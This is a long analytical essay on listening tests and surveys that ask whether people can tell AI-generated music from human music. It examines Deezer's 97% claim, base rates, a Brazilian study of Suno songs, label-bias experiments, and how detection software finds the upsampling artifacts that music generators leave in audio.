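The Independent reported that 97% of participants had failed to pick the human-made music. In the actual test, a participant could correctly identify the human track and still fail by mislabelling one of the others. The newspaper's wording describes a forced choice among three tracks, in which guessing would succeed 33% of the time and a 3% success rate would mean that nearly everyone had been misled.

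BGR's *AI-Generated Music Is Everywhere* inverted the 97% figure and reported that only 3% of listeners could tell the difference. All of those listeners could have passed by luck, so the survey doesn't show that even they could tell. DW's *AI music creates unease as it tops the charts* (2025) concluded that AI-generated audio "is really convincing". That would fairly describe all the machine tracks if listeners heard no difference, but not if most of them recognised one machine track and missed the other.

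Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) also restates the result more strongly, with the claim that 97% of people "could not hear the difference". This is a claim about perception, and O'Brien's listeners who suspected a trap may well have heard the difference.

Deezer has a commercial interest in the finding. It labels AI-generated music for its users and promotes itself as the first streaming platform to do so, and labels are more valuable if people can't hear the difference. It has also sold access to its detection software since January 2026. According to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), Billboard uses the software to find AI-generated tracks in its charts. The result may still be true, and Deezer did let a journalist hear and reuse the tracks. But Deezer has little reason to prefer a scoring method that would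 give a less striking result, so the missing details matter more than they would in a disinterested study.

The test came first, so it may also have influenced answers to the rest of the survey. 71% of the participants said the results surprised them, and 52% felt uncomfortable about not being able to tell the difference. People who have just learned they failed might be more inclined to ask for labels, and 80% agreed that fully AI-generated music should carry them. But the effect was probably small, because in 2026, when Deezer seems to have left out the listening test, 80% again wanted labels, this time for AI-assisted music as well.

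### Press quizzes

Journalists have run their own tests, usually with more songs and fewer controls. In April 2025, James O'Donnell of MIT Technology Review chose 12 genres, generated a song sample in each and looked for similar songs by people. He asked newsroom colleagues to spot the AI songs. Longreads' *AI is coming for music too* (2025) quotes his description of the quiz and its average score of 46%.

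If the quiz contained as many human songs as AI songs, as his description suggests, guessing would have scored 50%. The average was therefore close to chance, but results varied by genre, and in a few genres, especially instrumental ones, listeners were wrong more often than right. The quiz covered twelve genres, a broader sample of music than three rock tracks, but its listeners came from a newsroom, a much narrower group than Deezer's.

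The scoring makes the two results look further apart than they are. A listener who is right 46% of the time gets all three tracks right about 10% of the time, so under Deezer's rule O'Donnell could have reported that roughly 90% of his colleagues failed. His colleagues' 46% accuracy and the 43% average among O'Brien's ten listeners are both far above 3%, the share of people who passed Deezer's test, which could be misread as an accuracy figure.

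Later quizzes have repeated the 97% figure. *Human or AI* (Thanh, 2026) is a quiz in which readers of the Vietnamese news site VnExpress listen to a series of clips and label each one human or AI. Readers are told in the introduction that 97% of listeners could not distinguish the two. Those who take this seriously may trust their ears less, or suspect every good performance, before they hear the first clip. Such a quiz can be fun and may teach people what AI singing sounds like, but its scores would reveal little about the public because the readers chose to take it.

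### When a correct test score leads to wrong accusations

Even full results for Deezer's three tracks would not show how often people are right when they suspect that a song they hear in everyday life is machine-made. That also depends on the base rate, the share of machine-made music among everything they hear.

How often a listener is right when flagging a track as machine-made depends on the mix of tracks as well as the listener's hearing. Suppose a listener flags 70% of machine tracks and 30% of human tracks. In a test of 3,000 tracks with the same mix as Deezer's, the listener would flag 1,400 of the 2,000 machine tracks and 300 of the 1,000 human tracks, so 82% of the flags would be right. If the same listener heard 10,000 tracks, of which only 50 were machine-made, and flagged them at the same rates, the flags would fall on 35 machine tracks and 2,985 human tracks, and only about 1%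 of them would be right.

For any base rate *b*, the share of flags that are right is

0.70*b* / (0.70*b* + 0.30(1 − *b*))

Deezer publishes two very different base rates for AI-generated tracks, their share of deliveries and their share of streams. In October, Wendel (2026) announced in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that the service was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, up from about 75,000 in April and 10,000 in January 2025. On peak days they made up more than half of all deliveries. Yet they accounted for only 1% to 3% of streams, meaning plays by people or machines. A year earlier, Deezer had put their share of streams at about 0.5%.

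| Music the listener hears | Machine-made | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| The three tracks in the survey | 67% | 82% |
| Deezer uploads on peak days, 2026 | Just over 50% | About 70% |
| Deezer uploads, January 2025 | About 10% | 21% |
| Deezer streams, 2026 | 1–3% | 2–7% |
| Deezer streams, November 2025 | About 0.5% | 1% |

AI tracks make up a much smaller share of streams than of uploads because most of those uploaded each day are never streamed, and Deezer keeps the ones it detects out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. In 2025, Deezer classed up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks as fraudulent, meaning that someone had manipulated the count, compared with 8% of streams across its whole catalogue. If the same proportions hold for 2026, AI tracks make up about 0.2% to 0.5% of genuine listening, and our listener's accusations would again be right about 1% of the time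 or less.

Someone checking new uploads for a streaming service therefore has good reason to be suspicious, while a subscriber listening at home does not. Based on all streams, a subscriber who assumed that every song was made by humans would be right about 97% to 99% of the time. Anyone who made the same assumption in Deezer's test would fail. Participants who answered "human" too often may have brought a sensible expectation into a setting where it didn't apply.

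These figures are averages for one service that deliberately limits the reach of AI music. The share could be much higher on a service without such limits, or in a playlist of anonymous background music. The figures also rely on Deezer's own software to identify the tracks.

The two base rates are easy to mix up. The Jakarta Post's *Humans can no longer tell AI music from the real thing* (2025) gave the share of uploads that were completely AI-generated, over one in three, as the share of tracks streamed each day. The share of streams at the time was nearly 70 times smaller.

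### The 2026 survey and the playlists of new subscribers

Deezer and Ipsos surveyed another 9,000 people in the same eight countries for a second edition, published in November 2026. They don't seem to have repeated the blind test. Deezer's headline findings include no new score, and neither do *Deezer to launch AI music filter* (Terroy, 2026, Reuters) and *Deezer-Studie* (Schwarzkopp, 2026, in the German trade magazine MusikWoche). The 97% figure therefore still dates from October 2025, and the surveys can't show whether people have since become better or worse at recognising AI music.

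Deezer compared what people believe about their playlists with what the playlists contain. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Deezer's internal data showed that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined in October already had at least one fully AI-generated track.

The two percentages come from different groups. Ipsos asked the first question of survey participants who use any streaming service, while the second figure covers only new Deezer subscribers coming from other services, as Terroy points out. Nobody checked the survey participants' playlists, and Deezer doesn't report what the new subscribers believed about theirs. If the two groups had similar playlists, 43% of the survey participants would have no AI tracks while 74% believed they had none, so at least 31% would be mistaken.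 But people who transfer their playlists to a new service may listen to more music than the average user, or have different tastes.

"At least one track" is also an easy threshold to reach, so a large share of subscribers can meet it even when only a tiny share of the music is AI-generated. If everyone had 500 songs and AI tracks were scattered among them at random, about one AI track in every 590 songs would be enough for 57% of people to have at least one.

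The detection software's errors add up in the same way. Deezer says the software wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 human tracks. At a rate of one in 10,000, about 5% of people with 500 entirely human songs would have at least one wrongly flagged, and about 18% of people with 2,000 would. False alarms are therefore unlikely to explain most of the 57%, unless the software wrongly flags a few songs that thousands of people have saved.

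In some ways this is better evidence about everyday life than the blind test. People built these playlists for their own use, from the usual mix of human and machine music, and no experimenter was asking them to be suspicious. If many of them don't know what they have saved, that matters for labelling, but it doesn't show that they can't hear the difference. Someone may add a song after half listening, copy a friend's playlist, or notice that a singer sounds artificial and not care.

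Deezer could find out by asking new subscribers whether their playlists contain AI music and then scanning the playlists. It could then play each of these subscribers a few of their own saved tracks, some flagged as AI and some not, and ask which were machine-made.

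## Suno songs from Reddit paired with human songs

In the summer of 2025, Flavio Figueiredo and five colleagues at the Federal University of Minas Gerais in Brazil tested listeners on 30 songs, compared with three in Deezer's test. They put the answers online, whereas Deezer published one number. They presented the results that December at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, as *Echoes of Humanity*. When the researchers paired a machine song with a human song at random, listeners who picked one of the two as the machine's were right 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the two songs were similar, listeners were right 66% of the time.

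### Where the songs came from

The machine songs came from a Reddit forum where people share music they made with Suno. The group collected 33,626 posts from July 2023 to February 2025, left out the joke songs and downloaded about 12,400 recordings. The human songs came from a collection that another team had assembled in 2019 from Jamendo, a site for independent artists. Suno was released four years later, so it could not have made any of them.

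The researchers didn't write the prompts or generate the songs, which removes one way they could have influenced the result. But Reddit users had already chosen which songs to post, much as Cope chose which of EMI's pieces an audience would hear. Some posts were also labeled "Human Written Lyrics" or "Audio Upload", which suggests that a person supplied the words or some of the sound. The researchers kept those posts, so a few of the "AI" songs may be partly human-made.

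### Random pairs and similar pairs

For the random pairs, the researchers drew one Suno song and one human song in each of five genres: pop, rock, hip-hop, electronic and metal. That gave 25 possible pairs. Only five of these matched in genre, so a Suno metal song could end up beside a human pop song.

To choose the similar pairs, the researchers used CLAP, a neural network that turns a recording into a list of numbers. Recordings that sound alike get similar lists. The researchers considered only pairs from the same genre that scored at least 0.8 for similarity, where the maximum is 1. Fewer than 2.5% of pairs scored that high. From these they took the ten closest pairs that met their requirements for length and language. A later account by two members of the group gives the cut-off as 0.85, and the poster for *Echoes of Humanity* describes the pairs as the most similar quarter, so the published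 pairs are a better starting point for anyone repeating the test.

Each participant heard two random pairs and two similar pairs in shuffled order, without titles. A fifth pair, included as an attention check, consisted of the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony and a machine song that begins "This is not a human song, I'll say it right away".

Of the 653 people who logged in, 504 reached the fifth pair. The researchers kept the 337 who knew Beethoven's Fifth and answered that pair correctly, then dropped 29 who said they had heard any of the earlier songs. The remaining 308 people gave 1,232 answers. The fifth-pair check removed a third of those who reached it, including anyone who listened carefully but had never heard the Beethoven. It may also have raised the scores a little, because it removed people for failing an easy version of the task.

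The remaining participants spent an average of 2.98 minutes on each pair. Each song lasted from 1.5 to 4 minutes, so playing both in full took at least three minutes, and many participants must have decided after hearing only part of the music.

### Five possible answers

Every pair contained one machine song and one human song, but the answer options allowed for other combinations. Participants could identify the first or second song as AI, or answer "both", "neither" or "I cannot state". The table shows how they answered across all four pairs and what each answer implies about the two songs.

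| Answer | Share of answers | Machine song called AI | Human song called AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the machine song | 34% | Yes | No |
| Named the human song | 23% | No | Yes |
| Both | 20% | Yes | Yes |
| Neither | 16% | No | No |
| Could not say | 7% | – | – |

The rates of 53% and 66% are based only on the first two rows, which make up 57% of the answers. Of the answers in those rows, 60% were right, compared with 34% of all answers. The 34% figure has no obvious chance level, because picking among the five options at random would score 20%, while always naming a song and guessing which one would score 50%.

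Two accounts of the experiment miss this distinction. Sousa and Figueiredo's later *Humanness Percept* mistakenly describes the 57% as the share of correct answers. Scientific American's *Can AI Music Ever Feel Human?* reports that participants "chose correctly 53 percent of the time" without mentioning the people who declined to choose.

A true forced choice would have required everyone to name a song. The simplest of the group's statistical models implies that about 31% of all answers were right on the random pairs and 38% on the similar ones. If everyone who did not name a song had guessed at random, the scores would have been about 52% and 59%. Similar pairs would still have been easier, but by 7 percentage points instead of 13. People who decline to choose may be able to guess better than chance, in which case the scores would have been somewhat higher.

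Each answer can also be read as two yes/no judgements, one per song, so the "both" and "neither" answers, which the headline rates leave out, can be included. Excluding undecided answers, participants called the Suno song AI 58% of the time and the human song from Jamendo AI 46% of the time. The fooled rate is therefore 42%, d′ is about 0.3, and there is hardly any response bias.

If we treat the headline rates as forced-choice scores, 53% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.1 and 66% to about 0.6. The 53% score is not significantly different from chance, but with roughly 350 answers naming a song, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 58%. It is quite possible that listeners have a weak ability to tell the songs in random pairs apart, so the researchers' conclusion that they cannot is too strong.

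### Why a similar pair might be easier

Pairing similar songs can make it easier to tell which one is machine-made, because it removes other differences that could mislead the listener. Suppose a machine-made song sounds one point more artificial than a human song of the same genre, and electronic music sounds three points more artificial than rock. A listener who compares a human electronic track with a machine-made rock song will wrongly pick the human track as machine-made, because it sounds two points more artificial. If both tracks are electronic, only the one-point difference remains, and the listener will pick correctly.

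Mismatched songs can also raise the score. If every machine song had been electronic and every human song rock, participants could have succeeded by recognising the genre. Liu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) matched the styles of the machine and human music in *MUSEBENCH*, a collection of recordings for testing detection software, so that genre, tempo and production quality would not become superficial cues. In the Brazilian test, each source supplied one song per genre for the random pairs, so genre gave no clue to the source and could only distract participants.

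BachBot's listeners also did better when both versions of a chorale had the same tune. But cancelling out distractions is probably not the whole explanation. For that alone to raise d′ from 0.1 to 0.6, similar pairs would have to remove about 97% of the variation in listeners' impressions, which is hard to believe. If the true rates are closer, say 58% and 61%, which are both within the margins of error, removing about half of the variation would be enough.

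The random and similar pairs also had no songs in common, so the five machine songs in the random pairs may have been more convincing than the ten in the similar pairs. The researchers call their result causal because they randomised which pairs each person heard and in what order. That protects against differences between listeners, but it can't separate the effect of similarity from the effect of the songs. Playing each machine song to some people beside a close match and to others beside an unrelated song would separate them.

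### How firm the difference is

The group's models show how much the result depends on the songs. One model, which treats all pairs of the same type as equally difficult, estimates that a similar pair multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 1.8 (p = 0.0005). The full model lets each pair have its own difficulty and allows for differences between listeners. The estimate hardly changes, but its uncertainty more than doubles and p rises to 0.0999. The researchers describe the effect as significant in every version of the model because they use a threshold of 0.10. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the effect is not significant in the full model.

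Like Seo's Beethoven test, this comparison is limited by its small number of items. Suppose again that true accuracy varies from song to song with a standard deviation of 15 points. With five machine songs in one group and ten in the other, the gap between the groups would have a standard error of about 8 points even with unlimited listeners. A 13-point gap is then suggestive, but chance differences between songs could produce it.

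The full model's fit to the answers is weak evidence of what people can hear, because one of the model's inputs is which answer the participant gave, and "both", "neither" and "I cannot state" are always wrong. The model scores 0.44 on a measure of fit that runs from 0 to 1, which Sousa and Figueiredo regard as high for data on human behaviour. Knowing only whether a participant named a song would already give a score of about 0.40.

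Sound quality is another possible explanation. The researchers could not control how the Jamendo artists recorded and mixed their songs. They also left the Suno songs at 192 kilobits per second and the Jamendo songs at 320. They argue that this can't have mattered, since participants performed at chance on the random pairs. But if pairing similar songs makes small differences easier to hear, it would also make differences in recording or compression easier to hear. Converting all the files to the same format would have dealt with the difference in compression.

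### Who did better, and what they listened for

In the full model, participants who had played an instrument for more than ten years did clearly better than those who had played for less than a year. If someone with less than a year of experience were right half the time, a similar person with more than ten years would be right about 78% of the time. Prior knowledge of AI music services would raise accuracy from 50% to about 71%. The odds of a correct answer fell by about a quarter for every additional ten years of age.

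Five to ten years of formal musical education appeared to lower accuracy. This is probably an artefact, because people with formal training have usually also played for years, and the effect disappeared when the researchers left playing experience out of the model. Nearly three-quarters of the participants were native Portuguese speakers, and the songs were in English or had no words, but language made no detectable difference.

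None of these traits was assigned at random. People who know Suno may have learned what it sounds like, or people with a good ear for production may be more likely to try it. Training a random half of the participants on labelled examples would show whether knowing Suno's sound helps people tell its songs from human ones.

Participants could also explain their answers, and 140 of them left 317 comments. Three of the researchers sorted the comments by topic and analysed the 289 on which all three agreed. Vocals came up most often, followed by lyrics. Comments about vocals, sound and technical matters such as audio quality were associated with correct answers. That fits the results for songs with lyrics, where accuracy rose to 75% on similar pairs (a d′ of about 0.95) but stayed at 53% on random pairs.

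The comments about voices are often specific. One participant noticed that a singer never seemed to breathe, and another heard a noise at the end of each word. Lyrics may be a less useful clue because people wrote the words to some of the Suno songs. Several participants took silly or incoherent lyrics as a sign of AI, while one was almost certain that a song was human because its rhymes seemed too complex for a machine.

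Listeners may think of such reasons only afterwards, and those who comment may be more attentive than the rest. Sousa and Figueiredo also used software to isolate the voices and found that the machine voices had more energy between about 5,000 and 8,000 hertz, while the human voices had more below 1,000. They suggest that this is what participants described as "robotic" or "metallic". The link is plausible, but the two collections also differed in recording and compression, and nobody has tested whether removing the extra high frequencies would make the machine voices more convincing.

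### Newer generators

The machine songs could come from any version of Suno in use over a 19-month period, and all of those versions are now old. *IncrementDET* (2026), a study of detection software, dates the release of Suno v4.5+ to July 2025, while the listening test was still running, and v5 to September. In 2026 Suno launched models built on a major record label's catalogue, according to a Rolling Stone article cited in *A Stem-Agnostic Approach to Hybrid AI Music Detection* (2026). The 66% result therefore applies to Suno songs from early 2025 and before. Better singing would presumably lower it, since listeners got so much of their information from the voices.

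Even songs from the same service can vary a great deal. In *Melody or Machine* (2025), listeners compared pairs of songs for realism and quality, but were not asked where the songs came from. The researchers used these choices to calculate Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Songs from the generator Udio scored 1,093 in the researchers' own collection and 887 in an older one. On the usual Elo scale, listeners would prefer a newer Udio song to an older one about 77% of the time. The newer Udio songs and those from another generator, Riffusion, ranked above the human songs.

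Like the York group's ratings, that ranking doesn't show that people would mistake those songs for human work. One participant in the Brazilian test thought a track was "too perfect, too contrived to be Human".

More recent tests do not settle whether people can identify music from current generators. Chang and Jing's 2026 experiment did not use a commercial generator. A quiz described in Lancaster University's *Music editions* is closer to the Brazilian test. Players hear nine clips drawn at random from a collection of human and machine singing and label each voice as human or machine. By 20 July 2026, the quiz had 883 scored responses, with an average score of 4.92 out of 9, or 54.6%. This is reliably but only slightly above 50%, and corresponds to a d′ of about 0.23 if players had no response bias.

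The average in February had been 54.4%, so the summer's players did about as well as the earlier ones. This doesn't show that newer generators are as easy to recognise as older ones, because Lancaster doesn't say which generators made the clips and keeps adding to the collection. The players also volunteered, some as part of a training course.

The scores vary more than luck would explain. If every player had the same 54.6% chance on each clip, the variance of the scores would be about 2.2, but it was 2.71. Some players are probably better than others, as in the Brazilian test. Differences in response bias could also add to the variance if the collection has more of one kind of voice than the other.

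Listeners may get better at recognising machine singing as they become familiar with it, even while the singing improves. Only 34% of the Brazilian test's participants knew of AI music services in 2025, and those who did were more often right. Repeating the test every year with the same old pairs and an equal number of new ones would separate the two effects. Any change in scores on the old pairs would come from the listeners, and the gap between old and new pairs would show how much harder the newer generators are to recognise.

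## How beliefs about the composer change what listeners report

When listeners say a machine made a piece of music, they may have heard something mechanical in it, or they may just not have enjoyed it. A blind test usually records the same answer either way. Wu and Holmes (2026), in *Is there a “mind” behind the music*, asked whether people respond differently to music they believe a computer composed.

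### Six human pieces and a question about computers

In Wu and Holmes's first study, 99 American adults heard six one-minute instrumental clips, knowing only that a computer or a human had composed each one. Humans had composed all six, but the researchers played them from digital scores with music software so that a computer composer would seem plausible. After each clip, participants said whether they had imagined a story while listening and rated how engaging it was from 1 to 6. Then they guessed whether a computer or a human had composed it and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers combined these last two answers into a score from −100 (certainly a computer) to 100 (certainly a human).

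Participants imagined a story for about half of the clips. Three-quarters of participants imagined one for some clips but not others, and they gave an average score of 25 to the clips with a story and −17 to those without. Imagining a story was linked to higher scores for all six pieces, and the link was statistically significant for four of them.

The article's supplement, *AI-Composed Music & Imagined Narratives*, gives the scores for individual pieces. A light orchestral piece by Albert Ketèlbey, played on piano, scored 37, and a Mozart sonata movement scored 29. Schoenberg's Suite, Op. 29, from the 1920s, scored −54, so at least 54 of the 99 people must have taken it for a computer's work. The artificial orchestral sound can't be the whole reason, because a Beethoven overture rendered the same way scored close to zero. The suite is also atonal, meaning it has no home key, and it prompted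 the fewest stories.

Wu and Holmes leave open what causes the link between listeners' beliefs about the composer and the stories they imagine. Believing that a computer wrote a piece may stop people from imagining a story, but people who imagine a vivid story may also conclude that a human wrote the music. Some quality of the sound, such as atonality, could also influence both what people imagine and who they think wrote the piece.

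### What a label does on its own

The second study tested the first of these explanations. Another 300 people heard eight piano clips, four from the first study and four that Wu and Holmes generated with the program AIVA, using the human pieces as models. While each clip played, the screen showed either "Composer: Human" or "Composer: AI". Wu and Holmes assigned the labels at random, so half were false.

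Participants imagined a story for 57% of the clips with a human label and 50% of those with an AI label (p = 0.01), a difference of about one story in every 14 hearings. Average engagement was 3.42 with the human label and 3.23 with the AI label, a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation (p < 0.0001). The effect on stories was small, although the article reports a large partial η² of 0.67 for it. That figure mainly compares the label's effect with how much the effect varied among the eight pieces, so it shows that the effect was fairly consistent.

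Whether a human or AIVA had actually composed the piece made no detectable difference, though with four pieces of each kind the study could have detected only a large one. The label had a somewhat bigger effect on how strongly people felt that the music was meant to express something, with ratings falling from 4.14 to 3.78 on a six-point scale. Wu and Holmes suggest that people imagine fewer stories because they sense less intention behind the music.

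Two earlier studies by the same researchers used short descriptions of how each piece came about instead of labels. The results were in the same direction but mostly not statistically significant. In the larger study, with 298 people, 61% of the pieces described as human and 59% of those described as AI prompted a story.

Comparing the two main studies gives a rough idea of how much of the original link between belief and engagement comes from belief. In the first study, each extra point on the belief scale went with about 0.007 more points of engagement, or 1.4 points across the whole scale from −100 to 100. In the second, the labels changed engagement by only 0.19 points. If belief alone explained the link, the labels would have shifted belief by about 27 points out of 200. That seems too little for a plain statement on the screen, although some participants may have doubted it, and the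 studies used different people and partly different pieces. More likely, much of the link in the first study came from people's reactions influencing their guesses, or from the sound itself. An influence of reactions on guesses is more troubling for a blind test than the reverse, because the experimenter counts the guesses.

### A bias that comes and goes

Researchers suspected a prejudice against computer music long before generators like Suno existed. Moffat and Kelly (2006) asked a small group of people to rate pieces and guess whether humans or computers had composed them. *Assessing Emotion and Sensitivity of AI Artwork* (2022) reports that in every genre, participants preferred the pieces they thought humans had composed, but it objects that the design can't separate prejudice from real differences in quality.

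Its own first experiment removed that problem by showing 249 people in Spain the same video of a machine's piano improvisation and painting. Those who believed the artists were human reported more emotion (4.1 against 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 10, d = 0.35) and credited the artists with more sensitivity (5.8 against 4.0, d = 0.68). A second experiment with music alone gave similar results. As in Wu and Holmes's study, the label changed people's opinion of the artist more than what they reported about their own experience.

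Other studies have found little or no bias against computer-composed music. In Metacreation Lab's *Human Bias Against AI Composed Music*, 163 people ranked ten excerpts, half of them computer-composed, and showed no bias against the computer's music after learning which was which. Caputo's *A Study on the Perception of Algorithmic Composition Music* (2018) compared people who knew that they were hearing one piece by Bach and one by Cope's EMI with people who did not. The ratings leaned towards a bias, but most of the differences were not significant. In Hedrih's *An “AI” label fails to trigger negative bias* (2025), 64 students in Singapore heard eight cheerful pop songs from Suno under randomly assigned labels and reported more happiness and awe for the songs labelled as AI. The researchers had excluded some of the original 90 students for guessing the purpose of the study.

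The type of music may explain part of the disagreement. In *AI composer bias* (2022), an AI label did not change how much people liked electronic music, but it made them like human-sounding classical excerpts less. Perhaps a label matters less when people already suspect that a machine composed the music. It may also matter less once people have heard the music, as *Liking Without Endorsing* found for judgements of quality. A small effect that varies with the music would appear in some studies and not in others, especially when a study has only 64 participants.

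Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025), in *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, used a much wider range of music, with 76 instrumental tracks from the generators Suno and Stable Audio. Each of their 178 participants rated 18 tracks. One group knew that AI had made the music, a second believed it came from film soundtracks, and a third expected a mixture of human and AI music and had to guess the source of each track. The soundtrack group's average liking score was 3.15 out of 5, compared with 2.87 for the group that knew AI had made the music.

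When Stammer and colleagues adjusted for people's personalities and attitudes to AI, the difference shrank to 0.21 and was no longer significant (p = 0.07). They conclude that attitudes largely drove the original difference. That seems too strong, because they had assigned people to the groups at random and the groups had similar backgrounds. The confidence interval for the adjusted difference, −0.02 to 0.43, includes both zero and values larger than the original difference. The word "soundtrack" may also have pleasant associations of its own.

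The third group, whose task was most like an ordinary blind test, liked the tracks about as much as the group that knew AI had made them all (2.89 against 2.87). If suspicion of AI caused this, a blind test may lower people's opinion of everything they hear, including the human music.

A convincing story about human musicians might have the opposite effect. IET's *Can AI be music to our ears* describes how the researchers Bob Sturm and Oded Ben-Tal hired professionals to record an album of computer-generated tunes in the style of Irish folk music. They sent it to critics with an invented history of a musical family, the Ó Conaills, and almost all the critics praised it. No critics received the album with the true story, so the playing, or a musician's choice of tunes, may have influenced them more than the invented history did.

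### What people expect a machine to sound like

Listeners come to a test with expectations about how machine music sounds, and some of these expectations are widely shared. In *The Human Features of Music*, Kemper (2016) found that people judged melodies more artificial when they had more repetition, less sense of key and little change in pitch. Stammer and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Irish folk musicians took excessive repetition and rigid structure as signs of an AI tune, and associated variation and ornament with human tunes. In *AI composer bias*, people were more likely to attribute electronic music than classical music to an AI.

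Listeners' beliefs about how computer music sounds are not always accurate. Caputo describes a comparison of 200 pieces by Bach and the program EMI in which EMI's music was less repetitive and less predictable than Bach's. A listener who took repetition as the sign of a computer would have mistaken Bach's music for the program's.

Listeners' complaints about music they attribute to AI aren't consistent either. The youth orchestra members who judged Jukebox's music called the excerpts they attributed to AI random, abrupt and directionless, which is nearly the opposite of repetitive and rigid. One of them took an excerpt's familiar repeated patterns and simple chords as signs of a human. The specific faults vary, but listeners mostly describe music they attribute to AI negatively. In *Generating rhythm game music with jukebox*, the excerpts that people judged human drew 161 positive and 19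 negative descriptions, while those they judged AI drew 23 positive and 199 negative ones. About 90% of the descriptions matched the guess, positive for human and negative for AI, but only 66% of the guesses were correct.

Listeners may also come up with their reasons after they have guessed. *Can you tell AI music from human music* (The UCSD Guardian, 2026) describes a disguised test its author ran in 2023 with jazz and folk tunes. Listeners confidently cited complexity, repetition and melodic structure, but these features did not consistently correspond to the tunes' real origin.

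Real differences in quality can explain only part of the link between liking a melody and guessing that a human composed it. Chang and Jing estimated that students rated the six unrevised AI melodies in their test 4.28 out of 7 on average when they thought a human had composed the melody, and 3.41 when they thought an AI had. The students guessed before they rated, so the guess could have influenced the rating, though Chang and Jing leave open which influenced the other. But the gap of nearly 0.9 points is large compared with the usual effect of labels.

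Every track that Stammer and colleagues played was also AI-made, yet the third group's average ratings of how human a track sounded and how much they liked it correlated at 0.78. Part of this correlation comes from differences between the generators, since Suno's tracks scored higher than Stable Audio's on both measures. A company could therefore raise its fooled rate by making its music more pleasant.

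### How a wrong picture pushes scores below chance

Suppose a listener hears no difference between human and machine music but believes that machines make electronic music. The listener answers "machine" to 70% of electronic pieces and 30% of acoustic ones, whatever their origin. In a test with equal numbers of human and machine pieces, the score then depends entirely on which pieces the experimenter chose:

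| Pieces in the test | Machine pieces called machine-made | Human pieces called machine-made | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each kind are electronic | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% of machine pieces and 20% of human pieces are electronic | 62% | 38% | 62% |
| 20% of machine pieces and 80% of human pieces are electronic | 38% | 62% | 38% |

The second test gives a d′ of about 0.6, which makes the listener look skilled, and the third gives about −0.6. Response bias alone could not produce these values, because it would leave the score near 50% in all three tests.

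The fooled rate in the third test is 62%, which would look good for the machine if reported alone. But the listener also called 62% of the human pieces machine-made, which shows that the human pieces fitted the listener's idea of machine music better than the machine's own pieces did.

Some tests show how often listeners mistake human music for a machine's. Chang and Jing's students, who could also answer that a human and an AI had collaborated, attributed 25% of the human melodies and 31% of the AI melodies to AI. The gap was also small in the Brazilian test of Suno songs (46% of human songs against 58% of AI songs) and larger in the Jukebox test (39% against 70%). The cues listeners used therefore helped on average in all three tests, but they were strongly misleading for the calm pair of songs in Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri's test.

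An overall rate can still hide a stereotype. In the first test in the table, the listener seems to be guessing until the results are separated into electronic and acoustic pieces, which gives the 70% and 30%. Wu and Holmes's first study had the same pattern. The average score across all six pieces was 5, almost exactly undecided, although people were fairly sure a computer had written the Schoenberg. If an experimenter had paired that piece with a tuneful machine imitation of Mozart, most listeners would probably have picked the wrong one.

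Listeners with similar tastes can all be misled in the same way, and their result then depends on which music they enjoy more. When tastes differ, the errors partly cancel out and the average moves towards chance. Jukebox's excerpts averaged 2.85 out of 5 for musicality and the human ones 3.83, so people who attributed whatever they disliked to the machine would have done well without knowing how machine music sounds. The same habit would fail with the newer Udio songs in *Melody or Machine*, which ranked above the human songs.

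## Software that detects machine music people miss

Software can pick out much of the machine-made music that listeners mistake for human work. The best-understood programs measure traces that a generator leaves in the audio, rather than melody, harmony or quality. Whether two sets of recordings can be told apart therefore depends on who or what is comparing them.

### Detecting the decoder

A typical music generator has two parts. The first, often built like a language model, produces a compressed description of the music, and the second, the decoder, turns that description into sound. In *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025) set out to detect the decoder, which they expected to be easier than recognising a generator's typical musical patterns.

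The three Deezer researchers ran 25,000 human tracks through four programs that compress music and rebuild it, using nine settings. The copies had the same notes, performers and bitrate as the originals, so a classifier could not tell them apart by genre, for example. Their classifier was still right 99.8% of the time on 0.8-second snippets. It also flagged 99.9% of 2,500 snippets from 50 tracks by MusicGen, a generator that was absent from its training but uses the decoder from one of the four programs.

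Afchar and colleagues could often tell a copy from the original when they compared the two directly, but found it much harder without the original. They did not test this on other listeners.

### How upsampling creates peaks

In *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025), the same three researchers and Kamil Akesbi explained one of the traces. A decoder has to turn relatively few values per second into tens of thousands. Many do this in several steps, each of which inserts zeros between the existing values and then applies a short learned filter.

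Suppose a signal inside the decoder has 1,000 values per second and contains a constant part: 3, 3, 3, and so on. Inserting three zeros after each value gives 3, 0, 0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 0 at 4,000 values per second. The constant part now pulses 1,000 times a second, which adds peaks to the spectrum at 1,000 and 2,000 hertz. In general, if a step multiplies a rate of *f* values per second by *k*, the constant part produces peaks at

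0, *f*, 2*f*, …, ⌊*k*/2⌋*f*

where ⌊*k*/2⌋ is half of *k*, rounded down. The filter could cancel these peaks in principle, but it has so few adjustable values that it rarely removes them all. Later steps then copy whatever remains. The decoder of Encodec, one of the four programs, multiplies the rate by 8, 5, 4 and 2, or 320 in total, so the theory predicts 161 peaks. In the version that produces 48,000 values per second, they are 150 hertz apart.

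The positions of the peaks depend on the decoder's design. When the researchers trained another decoder, DAC, four times on three music collections, the peaks appeared in the same places each time, although their heights varied slightly.

To find the peaks, the detector averages a track's spectrum over time, which blurs the notes into a smooth slope. It then subtracts the slope and passes the remainder to a logistic regression, which assigns a weight to each frequency. Listeners can't average several minutes of sound this way, though strong peaks may be audible as a hiss.

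The method detected every test track from the versions of Suno and Udio used in training and wrongly flagged only 0.03% of human tracks. It also detected at least 99.9% of tracks from two versions of Suno not used in training, but only 40% from a second version of Udio. Another detector, SpecTTTra, reportedly detected 96% of the songs from that version, so they still differed from human recordings.

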